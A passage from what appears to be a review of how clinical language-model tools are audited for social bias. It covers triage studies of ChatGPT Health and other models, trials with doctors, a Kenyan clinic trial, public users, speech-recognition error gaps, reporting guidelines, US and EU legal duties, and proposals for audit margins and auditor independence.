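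A finished product also has parts that a bare model lacks, such as the banner with a crisis line number that ChatGPT Health can display. The researchers tested this banner on 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts. For one patient, it appeared in all 16 versions without laboratory results and in none of the 16 with normal results. This was a serious fault, because normal results have no bearing on the risk, but it did not fall on one group. In 12 of the 14 vignettes, the patient's race and sex made no difference because the banner appeared either every time or never.

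### Replies and a partial retest

The study drew wide attention for also finding that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 33 of 64 emergencies (52%). These 64 prompts covered only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In the *Peer Review File* published with the article, a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies. The researchers added stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta, and found no under-triage in 128 responses. The same reviewer then pointed out that 960 prompts are not 960 separate tests if most of the variations have no effect.

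OpenAI told Pulse, a British magazine for family doctors, that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product. The reviewer had similarly objected that a forced choice between lettered answers might produce different advice from an open conversation.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested that objection. They ran the 60 published vignettes, using the version of each in which the patient is a White man with no barrier or reassurance, on six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They did not test ChatGPT Health, which was not available in Australia, where they work. The table compares the original prompt with a rewrite in a patient's own style.

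| Wording | Form of answer | Level within the accepted range | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Patient's style | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's style | One letter | 84.4% | 21% |

Free text did not improve the scores, although critics of the forced choice had expected it to. But every free-text answer that counted as under-triage recommended same-day care. The scale had no same-day option, so the two language models that graded the free text scored these answers as "within 24–48 hours". Both graders were also among the six models being tested. In 60% of the free-text answers, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on something the patient was asked to check or report. A real user could have replied, but the test ended after one message.

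In a separate experiment on one asthma case, the answer format made an even larger difference for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It recommended emergency care in none of 25 runs when it had to choose a lettered option and in all 25 when it could write freely. Two Claude models recommended emergency care every time in both formats.

Most audits of social context also force a choice between fixed answers, so they might find a racial gap that doesn't occur in conversation or miss one that does. Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran all 16 versions of only two emergencies, on two models, and didn't repeat the comparisons by race, sex and barriers across the 60 vignettes. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 7 of 16 versions of the asthma case and 9 of 16 versions of the diabetic case, and its answers varied most when the prompt included the reassuring comment.

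A chatbot that makes mistakes equally often for all groups could still harm some more than others. *Solidarity or Segregation?* (2026), an article about ChatGPT Health and disparities in American care, argues that people without insurance or a regular doctor have nobody to catch a chatbot's mistake. Suppose the service wrongly tells 10% of people with an emergency to wait, whether or not they are insured. If someone else catches the mistake for 70% of the insured people and 30% of the uninsured, 3% of insured people with an emergency and 7% of uninsured ones will still wait. An audit that compared only the chatbot's answers would miss this difference.

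### Doctors who receive advice

Only a study with people can measure how clinicians act on a model's advice. They may ignore a biased model's bad advice, in which case it does no harm, or they may widen a gap between patients by following a fair model's advice for some and not others.

In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 American doctors a video of a patient with possible heart trouble. They randomised whether each doctor saw a White man or a Black woman play the patient, using the same script. The doctors answered four multiple-choice questions about urgency, risk and treatment. After each answer, they could consult GPT-4 and revise their response.

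| Patient in the video | Correct before GPT-4 | Correct after GPT-4 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| White man | 47% | 65% | 18 points |
| Black woman | 63% | 80% | 18 points |

The improvement was the same for both patients, so the gap between them hardly changed. The direction of the gap was unexpected, because an earlier experiment with the same videos, *The reduction of race and gender bias in clinical treatment recommendations* (2021), had found that clinicians referred the White man to the emergency department in 22% of responses and the Black woman in 14%. Goh and colleagues suggest that their doctors may have behaved differently because a researcher was watching them on a video call, or that the bias isn't consistent.

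They conclude that GPT-4 helped without introducing or worsening bias. That is true of this one case, but the design gave GPT-4 little chance to introduce any. For the first two questions, every doctor read the same prepared answer, whichever patient they had seen. Those questions tested whether doctors accept the same advice equally for two patients, not whether GPT-4 gives equal advice. The doctors wrote their own prompts only for the last two questions. With 25 doctors per group, the trial could also have missed a moderate difference in how they responded. Because the patients differed in both race and sex, opposite effects of the two could have cancelled out.

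The largest trial with real patients took place in 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers, who provide much of the country's primary care, to work with or without a language model built into the record system. The model checked their notes as they wrote and raised alerts. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients and counted how many had a treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

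Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the model and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers found no evidence that the effect varied by the patient's sex or age.

That subgroup result is weak because there were only 196 failures in total. If these were split evenly between the sexes, the trial would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if one sex's odds ratio was about 2.2 times the other's. The other subgroups were time of day and day of the week, so the trial did not test for differences by income, education or language.

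Clinicians often did not fully follow the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the most serious alerts and found that clinicians had followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts judged 92% of the alerts mostly or entirely safe and appropriate. Agweyu and colleagues report these rates only for all patients together. If clinicians dismiss good alerts more often for some groups, even an accurate model could widen a gap between groups, so later trials should report the rates by group.

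### Members of the public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use their usual sources, mostly search engines or health websites. Each person read up to two of ten invented scenarios, including one about a kidney stone, then named the possible conditions and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

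The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3% when given the scenarios directly. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action and worse at naming conditions.

Some of the loss came from people leaving out information that the model needed, which happened in the first message of 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read. Some came later, when people did not use a correct suggestion from the model. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one received advice from the model to seek emergency care and the other received advice to lie down in a dark room.

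Both kinds of failure could easily differ between groups. Someone less fluent in English may leave out more, or may struggle to pick the right suggestion from several. Bean and colleagues matched their groups to the national population and recorded each participant's education and English fluency, but their main results combine all participants, with a breakdown by sex in the supplement. They also recruited online and required participants to speak English, which excluded many of the people likely to have the most trouble. The participants were acting out someone else's illness, so they did not feel the fear or pain of a real one.

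Simulated users are a poor substitute for people. When the researchers had a language model play the participants, it chose the right action 57.3% of the time, more often than the real participants did. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated users were either right every time or wrong every time, whereas real people's choices varied. An auditor who used simulated patients to test for differences between groups could therefore miss those that arise from how people explain themselves.

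### When the software mishears the patient

Note-taking tools record a visit, transcribe it with speech recognition and have a language model write the note. If the transcript is less accurate for some speakers, their notes may be worse even if the language model treats everyone alike. An audit that starts from written text can't detect this.

Researchers usually measure transcripts by the word error rate:

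$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here *S* is the number of words the software replaced with others, *D* the number it left out, *I* the number it added, and *N* the number the person said. Every error counts equally in this rate, however much it changes the meaning. If a patient says, "I have not had a fever since Monday", and the software drops "not", the error rate is only 1 in 8, or 12.5%, but the transcript has the opposite meaning.

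*Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era* (Alabbad and Alhoshan, 2026) describes Zolnoori and colleagues' study of home nursing visits. Amazon's general transcription service had a median error rate of 50% for Black patients and 33% for White patients. Its medical version did no better, at 54% and 37%. OpenAI's Whisper showed no significant difference between the groups, but its error rates were higher than Amazon's for both, at 72% and 75%. Whisper would therefore rank first if the systems were compared only on the gap between groups.

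Studies of regional accents in English have found similar disparities. A language model can correct some transcription errors by guessing the intended words from context. According to the review, Adedeji and colleagues found that this lowered the error rate for accented English but did not consistently close the gap between regions. A model that fills in a garbled sentence may also write something plausible that the patient never said.

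Alabbad and Alhoshan reviewed 19 studies that combined speech recognition with language models in health care. More than half used Whisper. The studies reported that the tools cut documentation time by 30% to 90%, but they rarely tested systematically for differences between groups of speakers. The field still lacks an experiment in which people with different accents read the same consultation aloud and clinicians check the finished notes for missing or wrong facts.

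### How little evidence comes from use

*Large language models in healthcare* (Ferreira and Rosa, 2026) reviewed 78 studies published between 2019 and April 2026. Only 9 (11%) examined a model in real clinical use, while 17 used simulated work and 52 relied on benchmarks or old records. Eighteen studies (23%) reported any analysis of bias, and 5 (7%) compared groups of patients specified in advance. Nine described how to monitor the tool after its introduction.

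These shares describe only the review's sample, not the whole field. The earlier review by Omar and colleagues found 24 studies of demographic disparities alone, more than the 18 studies with a bias analysis in Ferreira and Rosa's review. But a broader search would probably add mostly tests on vignettes, which are much cheaper to run than trials in clinics. Ferreira and Rosa also did not formally assess the quality of the studies they included.

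North American institutions produced 56% of the studies, while sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and Latin America each had fewer than three. The places with the fewest studies include many where a model's advice might replace a doctor's instead of supplementing it. The Kenyan trial, which appeared two months after the review's search ended, would add thousands of real patients to the evidence, but the only social characteristics it compared them by were sex and age.

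## Audit procedures, reporting rules and legal duties

The audits described so far use different cases, measures and passing thresholds, so a hospital can't easily compare their conclusions. In Young and Matthews's triage study, for example, DeepSeek disfavored women most clearly but stayed below the researchers' threshold for systematic bias.

A second team should be able to repeat an audit and reach the same verdict. To do so, it needs to know exactly what the first team ran and apply the same rule for turning results into a pass or a fail. Published procedures describe the tests fairly well but define the pass/fail rule poorly, and the law does little to correct this.

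### Procedures for running an audit

A five-step framework in *npj Digital Medicine* (2025) covers the whole life of a clinical tool. The auditor first agrees on the audit's purpose with stakeholders such as patients, clinicians and managers. The next three steps are to fit the model to the local patients, test it on realistic clinical scenarios and review the results. The last step is to monitor for drift, a change in the model or its patients that makes earlier results out of date. Duke Health's *Guest Editorial* also treats fairness as ongoing work throughout a tool's life, because bias can enter through workflows and staff decisions as well as through the model.

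Starting with stakeholders makes sense because they know which failures would cause harm. But the framework lets the participants in each audit choose the groups, measures and pass mark, so two hospitals could follow every step and reach opposite verdicts on the same product. It works better as a plan for one hospital than as a test that others can repeat.

Chen and Alsentzer (*NEJM AI*, 2025) argue for rethinking bias audits for generative models. Two of their examples are software that drafts replies to patients' messages and mental health chatbots. Both are hard to audit with counterfactual pairs, for different reasons.

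A clinician reads each drafted reply before it goes out, and may improve a curt draft for one patient but send one unchanged to another. The auditor would therefore have to compare the messages that patients receive as well as the drafts. With a chatbot, once the model answers two patients differently, their next messages differ too, and by the tenth exchange the conversations are no longer comparable. A second team with its own simulated patients would get different conversations. Publishing a fixed script of the patient's messages would make the test repeatable but somewhat less realistic.

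The most repeatable procedure comes from Bellibatlu and colleagues, who published it with FairMedAgent, their software for auditing clinical agents. It has four steps:

1. Run every version of each case several times. Mix the versions in random order, record the time of each run, and change nothing between runs of the same version.
2. Report the flip rate separately for each decision.
3. Set each flip rate beside the instability floor for that decision, measured on both versions, and use a paired test to check which way the decisions moved.
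4. State the sampling settings, and use the same ones as the deployed tool.

The random order matters because a company can update a hosted model without changing its name. If an auditor runs all the cases with housed patients on Monday and all those with homeless patients on Tuesday, any change in the answers caused by an update on Monday night will look like an effect of housing. When Bellibatlu and colleagues sent 400 requests to one hosted model, the service returned 48 different system fingerprints, codes that identify the set-up behind each answer.

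Measuring a model's baseline run-to-run variation for each decision is a stronger check than comparing totals across runs. For the journal version of the Mount Sinai emergency study, Omar and colleagues reran 100 vignettes five times and found no significant difference between the repetitions. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that totals can be stable while individual decisions change. For example, a model could rate half of the cases as urgent in every run but pick a different half each time.

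Repeating runs is expensive. Ten runs of one version of sixteen cases took 800 calls to the model, because the agent makes five calls per patient. To plan the number of cases, Bellibatlu and colleagues aim for 25 flips and divide by the floor *f*:

$$N = \frac{25}{f}$$

Their floor of 8.7% gives 289 cases. Their earlier estimate of 13.6%, from four vignettes, would have given 184, so a floor estimated from a handful of cases is a poor basis for planning. The number of cases needed also varies by decision, from 140 for the least stable to 1,125 for the most stable. They describe the target of 25 flips as illustrative, and it is low. With 25 flips, the exact test is significant at the 5% level only if at least 18 go the same way, a difference of about 4 percentage points in 289 cases.

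The researchers' own study suggests that the procedure makes an audit only partly repeatable. Anyone can check the arithmetic, because they published the output of every run and a script that recalculates each number in the paper. They also committed to several choices beforehand, recording them in a public repository that dates every change, though not in an outside registry. Repeating the runs would be harder, because the researchers could not confirm which Claude models had answered and did not log how often the models run on a laptop had needed a second attempt.

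The number of runs also affected one of their conclusions. After six runs per model, Llama 3.1 and Phi-3 Mini seemed unstable on the same kinds of decision (*p* = 0.033), and the six models appeared to fall into groups. After ten runs the *p*-value was 0.058, and Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew the grouping. An auditor who can decide when to stop running the model can choose between those two results, so a standard has to fix the number of runs in advance.

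The four-step procedure does not define how large a difference is acceptable, so two teams could agree on every number and still disagree about whether a hospital should use the tool.

### What a published study has to report

Journals rely on reporting guidelines, which are checklists of what a paper should contain. The main one for this field is TRIPOD-LLM, which Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025) developed through rounds of expert consultation and presented in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*. It has 19 main items divided into 50 subitems, 32 of which apply to every kind of study. The table covers the items that matter most to an audit of social context.

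| Subject | What the study should report | What the guideline leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name, version, last training date and, for closed models, the date of the test | What to do if the company doesn't disclose the version |
| Settings | Prompts, seed, temperature and the consistency of the outputs | How many times to repeat each prompt |
| Data | Whether quality checks were similar across social groups | Whether to give results for each group |
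| Human raters | Qualifications, instructions, demographics and agreement | How much agreement is enough |
| Updates | Performance after any update to the model | When an update calls for a new test |
| Interpretation | Fairness, in light of the study's aims and earlier work | What counts as fair |

Some of these items would have answered questions that earlier audits left open. The raters' backgrounds matter, for example, because physicians and equity specialists in the study by Pfohl and colleagues disagreed about how much bias there was. The test date matters for any hosted model because its owner can change the model.

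The guideline by Gallifant and colleagues emphasizes fairness and includes it in the description of data and the discussion of results, but no item calls for reporting performance by patient group. A study of a triage tool could therefore complete the whole checklist without reporting how often the tool under-triages women.

Another gap is that the items on registration, study protocols and patient involvement apply only to studies in healthcare settings. A team that tests a model on vignettes therefore doesn't have to disclose whether it chose its main comparison before or after seeing the results. A less careful team than Young and Matthews could have published only the six comparisons in the pain audit that remained significant after the narrower correction.

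Gallifant and colleagues wrote the checklist to make studies transparent, and they set no pass mark. A paper can meet every item even if the model it describes is biased or the audit is badly designed. But a paper that meets every item gives a second team most of the information it needs to repeat the study.

### Duties under American law

The American rule closest to this subject, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, applies to hospitals. It prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money (Department of Health and Human Services [HHS], 2026). The regulation under this law includes a section on patient care decision support tools, 45 CFR 92.210 (Federal Register, 2024).

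That section bans discrimination through the use of such tools. Hospitals and other covered organisations have a continuing duty to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. For each tool they find, they must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination. The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections and Advance Health Care* summarises this as a duty to take steps to identify and mitigate discrimination. The regulation does not prescribe a test or set a threshold.

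The definition of a tool includes paper triage flowcharts as well as software, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*. A language model that suggests ESI levels clearly falls within it. It's less clear when such a model has an "input that measures race". A risk calculator has a box for race, whereas a language model processes a whole note, which may state the patient's race, imply it or omit it. A cautious hospital would assume that any tool that processes free text is covered.

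The rule does not cover much of what audits have found. Housing, income and insurance are not protected grounds, so the very large effect of homelessness on GPT-4o's mental-health referrals would not by itself breach the rule. Nor would giving frequent visitors lower priority, the most consistent harm in Jarrett and colleagues' test. Limited English is usually covered, because American law treats it as closely tied to national origin. A federal court struck down the rule's gender-identity provisions in *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, and in June 2026 HHS announced that the core protections remained in effect.

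These duties apply to hospitals but not to most software companies. For example, a company that sells a chatbot directly to the public and takes no federal health funding has no duty under Section 1557.

A second change affects which evidence counts. Lawyers use the term "disparate impact" when a neutral rule falls harder on one race, as distinct from treating people differently because of their race. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a new rule that removes disparate impact from HHS's regulations under Title VI, the 1964 law against racial discrimination in federally funded programmes.

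When a model answers counterfactual pairs differently, that is evidence of different treatment, because only the label changes. The cost-based algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues examined is a case of disparate impact, because it disadvantaged Black patients without using race. Under the new rule, the department will find it harder to act against such a tool, at least under Title VI. Section 1557 has its own regulation, so it is uncertain how far the change affects decision support tools.

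**Disclosure by software companies** is also ending. From January 2025, certified record software that offered a predictive tool had to show users 31 facts about it, as Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains. These facts covered the tool's funding, intended patients, known risks, training data, validation and upkeep. Developers also had to apply risk management to these tools. The criterion in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) also required software to support such disclosures for simpler rule-based tools.

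In October 2026 the same office, which oversees health information technology, removed both duties in its HTI-5 rule. The rule cuts 14 of the 60 certification criteria and revises seven, and the government expects it to save $1.5 billion (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) describes the discarded disclosures as AI model cards. Most of the rule takes effect on 27 December 2026 and the rest on 1 January 2027 (ONC, 2026, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*).

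A hospital must still make reasonable efforts to find tools that could discriminate, but the company that built the tool no longer has to provide the information that would help. A hospital can ask for that information in its contract, and a large one may get it. Health organisations had been seeking more federal help. Olsen (2026) reported in *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* that in June 2026 they wanted the department to support them in evaluating AI tools.

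The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Since 2016, American law has exempted some software that gives recommendations to health professionals, if the professionals can independently review the basis for each recommendation and don't have to rely mainly on the software. Software that advises patients directly doesn't qualify for this exemption.

The exemption is based on the assumption that a professional can catch a bad recommendation by reading the reasons given for it. The evidence is against this assumption for social bias. When Wang and colleagues tested teams of models, the explanations given for decisions that differed by race never mentioned race.

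If software needs FDA review, its manufacturer must show that it is safe and effective. Draft FDA guidance from January 2025 recommends reporting performance for demographic subgroups but sets no maximum gap between them. A manufacturer can also agree with the FDA in advance on a change plan that lists the updates it intends to make and how it will test each one. It can then release those updates without a new application. The plan could include a paired test of social details, which would be one of the few ways to make retesting legally compulsory.

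### Europe, the World Health Organization and accreditors

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring an audit. The systems it treats as high-risk include AI that is, or is part of, a medical device needing outside approval, and AI that triages emergency patients. A company that provides a high-risk system must examine its data for biases that could harm people or lead to unlawful discrimination. It must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds, which the company itself sets beforehand.

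Hospitals that use a high-risk system must follow its instructions and monitor how it performs. Before first using a listed system, such as a triage tool, public hospitals must also assess its effect on people's fundamental rights. If a system turns out not to comply, the provider must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties to listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for medical devices. Hospitals and companies can confirm the dates in the current consolidated text of the regulation.

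The World Health Organization's 2024 guidance on large multi-modal models (models that can take in text, images and other data) is not legally binding, but it goes further on auditor independence than the binding rules do. It recommends that governments require independent third-party audits after a model's large-scale release, with the published results broken down by characteristics such as age, race and disability.

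The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, issued voluntary guidance with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. It recommends that hospitals assess AI tools for risk and bias, monitor them in use and report safety problems confidentially.

| Rule or guidance | Who has to act | Is a test required? | Limit on the gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1557 (45 CFR 92.210) | Hospitals and others with federal health funding | No, only reasonable efforts | None |
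| HTI-5 | Developers of certified record software | No, and disclosure duties end | None |
| US device law | Manufacturers of software that counts as a device | Yes, of safety and effectiveness | None |
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems, and to a lesser extent hospitals | Yes, once the duties apply | The provider sets its own |
| World Health Organization | Governments (voluntary) | Recommended, by an independent auditor | None |
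| Joint Commission | Accredited hospitals (voluntary) | Recommended | None |

Nowhere in this table does an official body state how large a difference between two groups of patients is too large.

### What a usable standard would have to fix

The example below is invented and describes a tool that suggests ESI levels. Other choices would be reasonable, but each row needs an answer before the audit begins, because a different answer in any row could change the verdict.

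| What to fix | Example |
|---|---|
| Attributes | Race, sex, age, disability, housing and limited English, plus one group that local patients choose |
| Cues | An explicit label and two indirect cues for each attribute, with a control edit for each |
| Main measure | Signed difference in the share of patients at level 1 or 2 |
| Margin | 5 percentage points |
| Cases and runs | 2,000 cases, with one run of each version, and ten runs of both versions of 100 cases to measure the floor |
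| Configuration | Model version, host, settings, full instructions and all the software around the model |
| Retesting | After any change to the configuration, and every six months |
| Auditor | Someone with no stake in the sale of the tool |
| Failure | Nurses stop seeing the tool's suggestion until it passes on new cases |

An acceptable-action band for each case would also catch advice that is equal but wrong.

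The audit needs this many cases because of the 5-point margin. The table assumes that the model's decision differs in 20% of pairs and that the tool has to pass an equivalence test with that margin. It gives the chance of passing for a tool with no gap and for one with a true gap of 2 points, which this standard would count as harmless. It also gives the chance that two honest teams, each with its own cases, would reach opposite verdicts on the second tool.

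| Cases | No gap: passes | 2-point gap: passes | 2-point gap: two teams disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 700 | 81% | 55% | 50% |
| 2,000 | Over 99% | 91% | 16% |
| 3,000 | Over 99% | 98% | 4% |

With 200 cases, the confidence interval is too wide to fit inside the 5-point margin, so even a perfectly fair tool fails. With 700, the second tool is about as likely to pass as to fail. The audit needs either thousands of real records, as in Young and Matthews's triage study, or repeated runs of each case to reduce the noise. Most published audits use hand-written vignettes, which are too few for this margin when the decision is this unstable.

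### Fixed thresholds or local judgement

The main argument for a fixed national threshold is that it would prevent interested parties from choosing one that suits them. A company that sets its own margin, as the EU AI Act allows, has an incentive to choose a wide one, and a hospital that has already paid for a tool has an incentive to judge the tool's gap acceptable. A single threshold would also let buyers compare products and let small clinics interpret the results without a statistician.

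Many hospitals are not in a position to judge what the margin should be, and may not set one if the choice is left to them. Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, listed inadequate governance of AI as a top threat to patients in 2025.

The case against a single number is that it ignores what the decision is for. A 5-point gap in urgent triage for chest pain could lead to deaths, while the same gap in the wording of appointment reminders would be a nuisance. The groups being compared also matter. If a third of a clinic's patients speak Somali, a gap between Somali speakers and other patients matters more there than a national average would suggest. *Risk Stratified Governance for Clinical LLM Use* describes a 2026 framework that sorts uses into low, moderate, high and critical risk, with more oversight at each higher tier and clinicians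 leading the local review.

An audit's result can depend on whether it measures the ratio between two groups' rates or the difference between them. American employment regulators have long used a four-fifths rule, which treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as a warning sign. If a triage tool gives an urgent level to 40% of housed patients and 30% of homeless patients with the same illnesses, the ratio is 75% and the tool fails. At a second hospital, where patients are sicker and all need urgent care, the rates are 95% and 85%. The ratio is 89%, so the tool passes, although the gap is still 10 percentage points and homeless patients are three times as likely to miss out on an urgent level.

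A threshold is also easy to game if the test cases aren't fixed. A company could get a gap of zero by testing its product only on patients whose treatment is obvious.

These objections are good reasons not to set a single margin for all of medicine. They are weaker against a table of default margins, one for each type of decision, set in advance by clinicians and patients and accompanied by a required set of cases. Hospitals could use local knowledge to tighten a margin or add a group, but they could not loosen a margin, since that would mostly serve the seller. This requires agreement on the first set of margins, and so far researchers have only offered their own, such as the 5-point gap at which Alamoudi and colleagues would start an investigation.

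### The exact configuration, and when to test again

An audit's verdict applies to the product as tested. In Young and Matthews's audits, changing the host altered Gemma 3's opioid doses, and adding a fairness instruction made some models' triage levels less stable. A report that Gemma 3 passed would therefore mean little without stating the host and the instructions used. For a tool with several agents, the tested configuration also includes which agents receive which other agents' answers.

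FairMedAgent tests a model on its own. Bellibatlu and colleagues note that a real triage assistant may also look up guidelines, block some answers or check orders before they go through, and that their results therefore don't describe a finished product. A hospital should audit the system its nurses will use, with the same settings.

Audits of hosted models are hard to keep current because the supplier can update a model without notice. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend repeating the whole procedure whenever the model behind the service may have changed, but that is difficult to know in practice. A hospital could rerun a small fixed set of cases every week and order a full audit if the answers shift. It could also require the supplier to announce changes and keep the old version available until the new one has passed the audit.

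### Who runs the audit

A company knows its product best and can test it before release, but it also profits if the product passes. Under the EU AI Act, a provider can carry out the conformity assessment of a triage system listed as high-risk itself, though a tool that is also a medical device may need assessment by an outside body. American law doesn't require an outside auditor to check for bias.

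An audit's independence depends on who writes the cases, sets the margin and judges the answers, as well as who signs the report, because any of these people can bias the result. For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues kept the clinician who reviewed their acceptable-action bands off the author list. A developer's fee can also compromise an outside auditor who hopes for repeat business. A regulator or a group of hospitals could avoid this by collecting the fee and assigning the auditor.

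Paying for audits jointly would also help with cost. The hospitals least able to afford an audit often have the most reason to want one. Measuring the floor on both versions of 289 cases, with ten runs per version and five calls per run, takes 28,900 model calls for a single social detail.

### After a failed audit

Publishing a failure warns other hospitals, but it can also show people how to exploit a weakness before the company has fixed it. Bellibatlu and colleagues plan to tell the company first if a later audit finds a systematic difference in an important decision. That is reasonable if there is a deadline, because without one other hospitals could go on using the tool for months without knowing about the problem.

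The company then needs to show that its repair works on cases other than the ones the tool failed. A developer can train a model until it gives equal answers to 2,000 known patients and change little about how it treats the next one. Bellibatlu and colleagues intend to keep part of their collection of cases sealed so that repairs can be tested on unseen cases. If the tool has been under-triaging people who sleep in their cars, the hospital should also review recent cases in which such patients went home.

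Switching the tool off may not be fairer, because whatever replaces it could also be biased. The nurses in Bordeaux, for instance, appear to have had a slight bias against women. A paper flowchart could be biased too, and Section 1557 also covers flowcharts. Unless the hospital has measured its nurses or its flowchart on the same decisions, it can't tell whether homeless patients will wait less without the tool.
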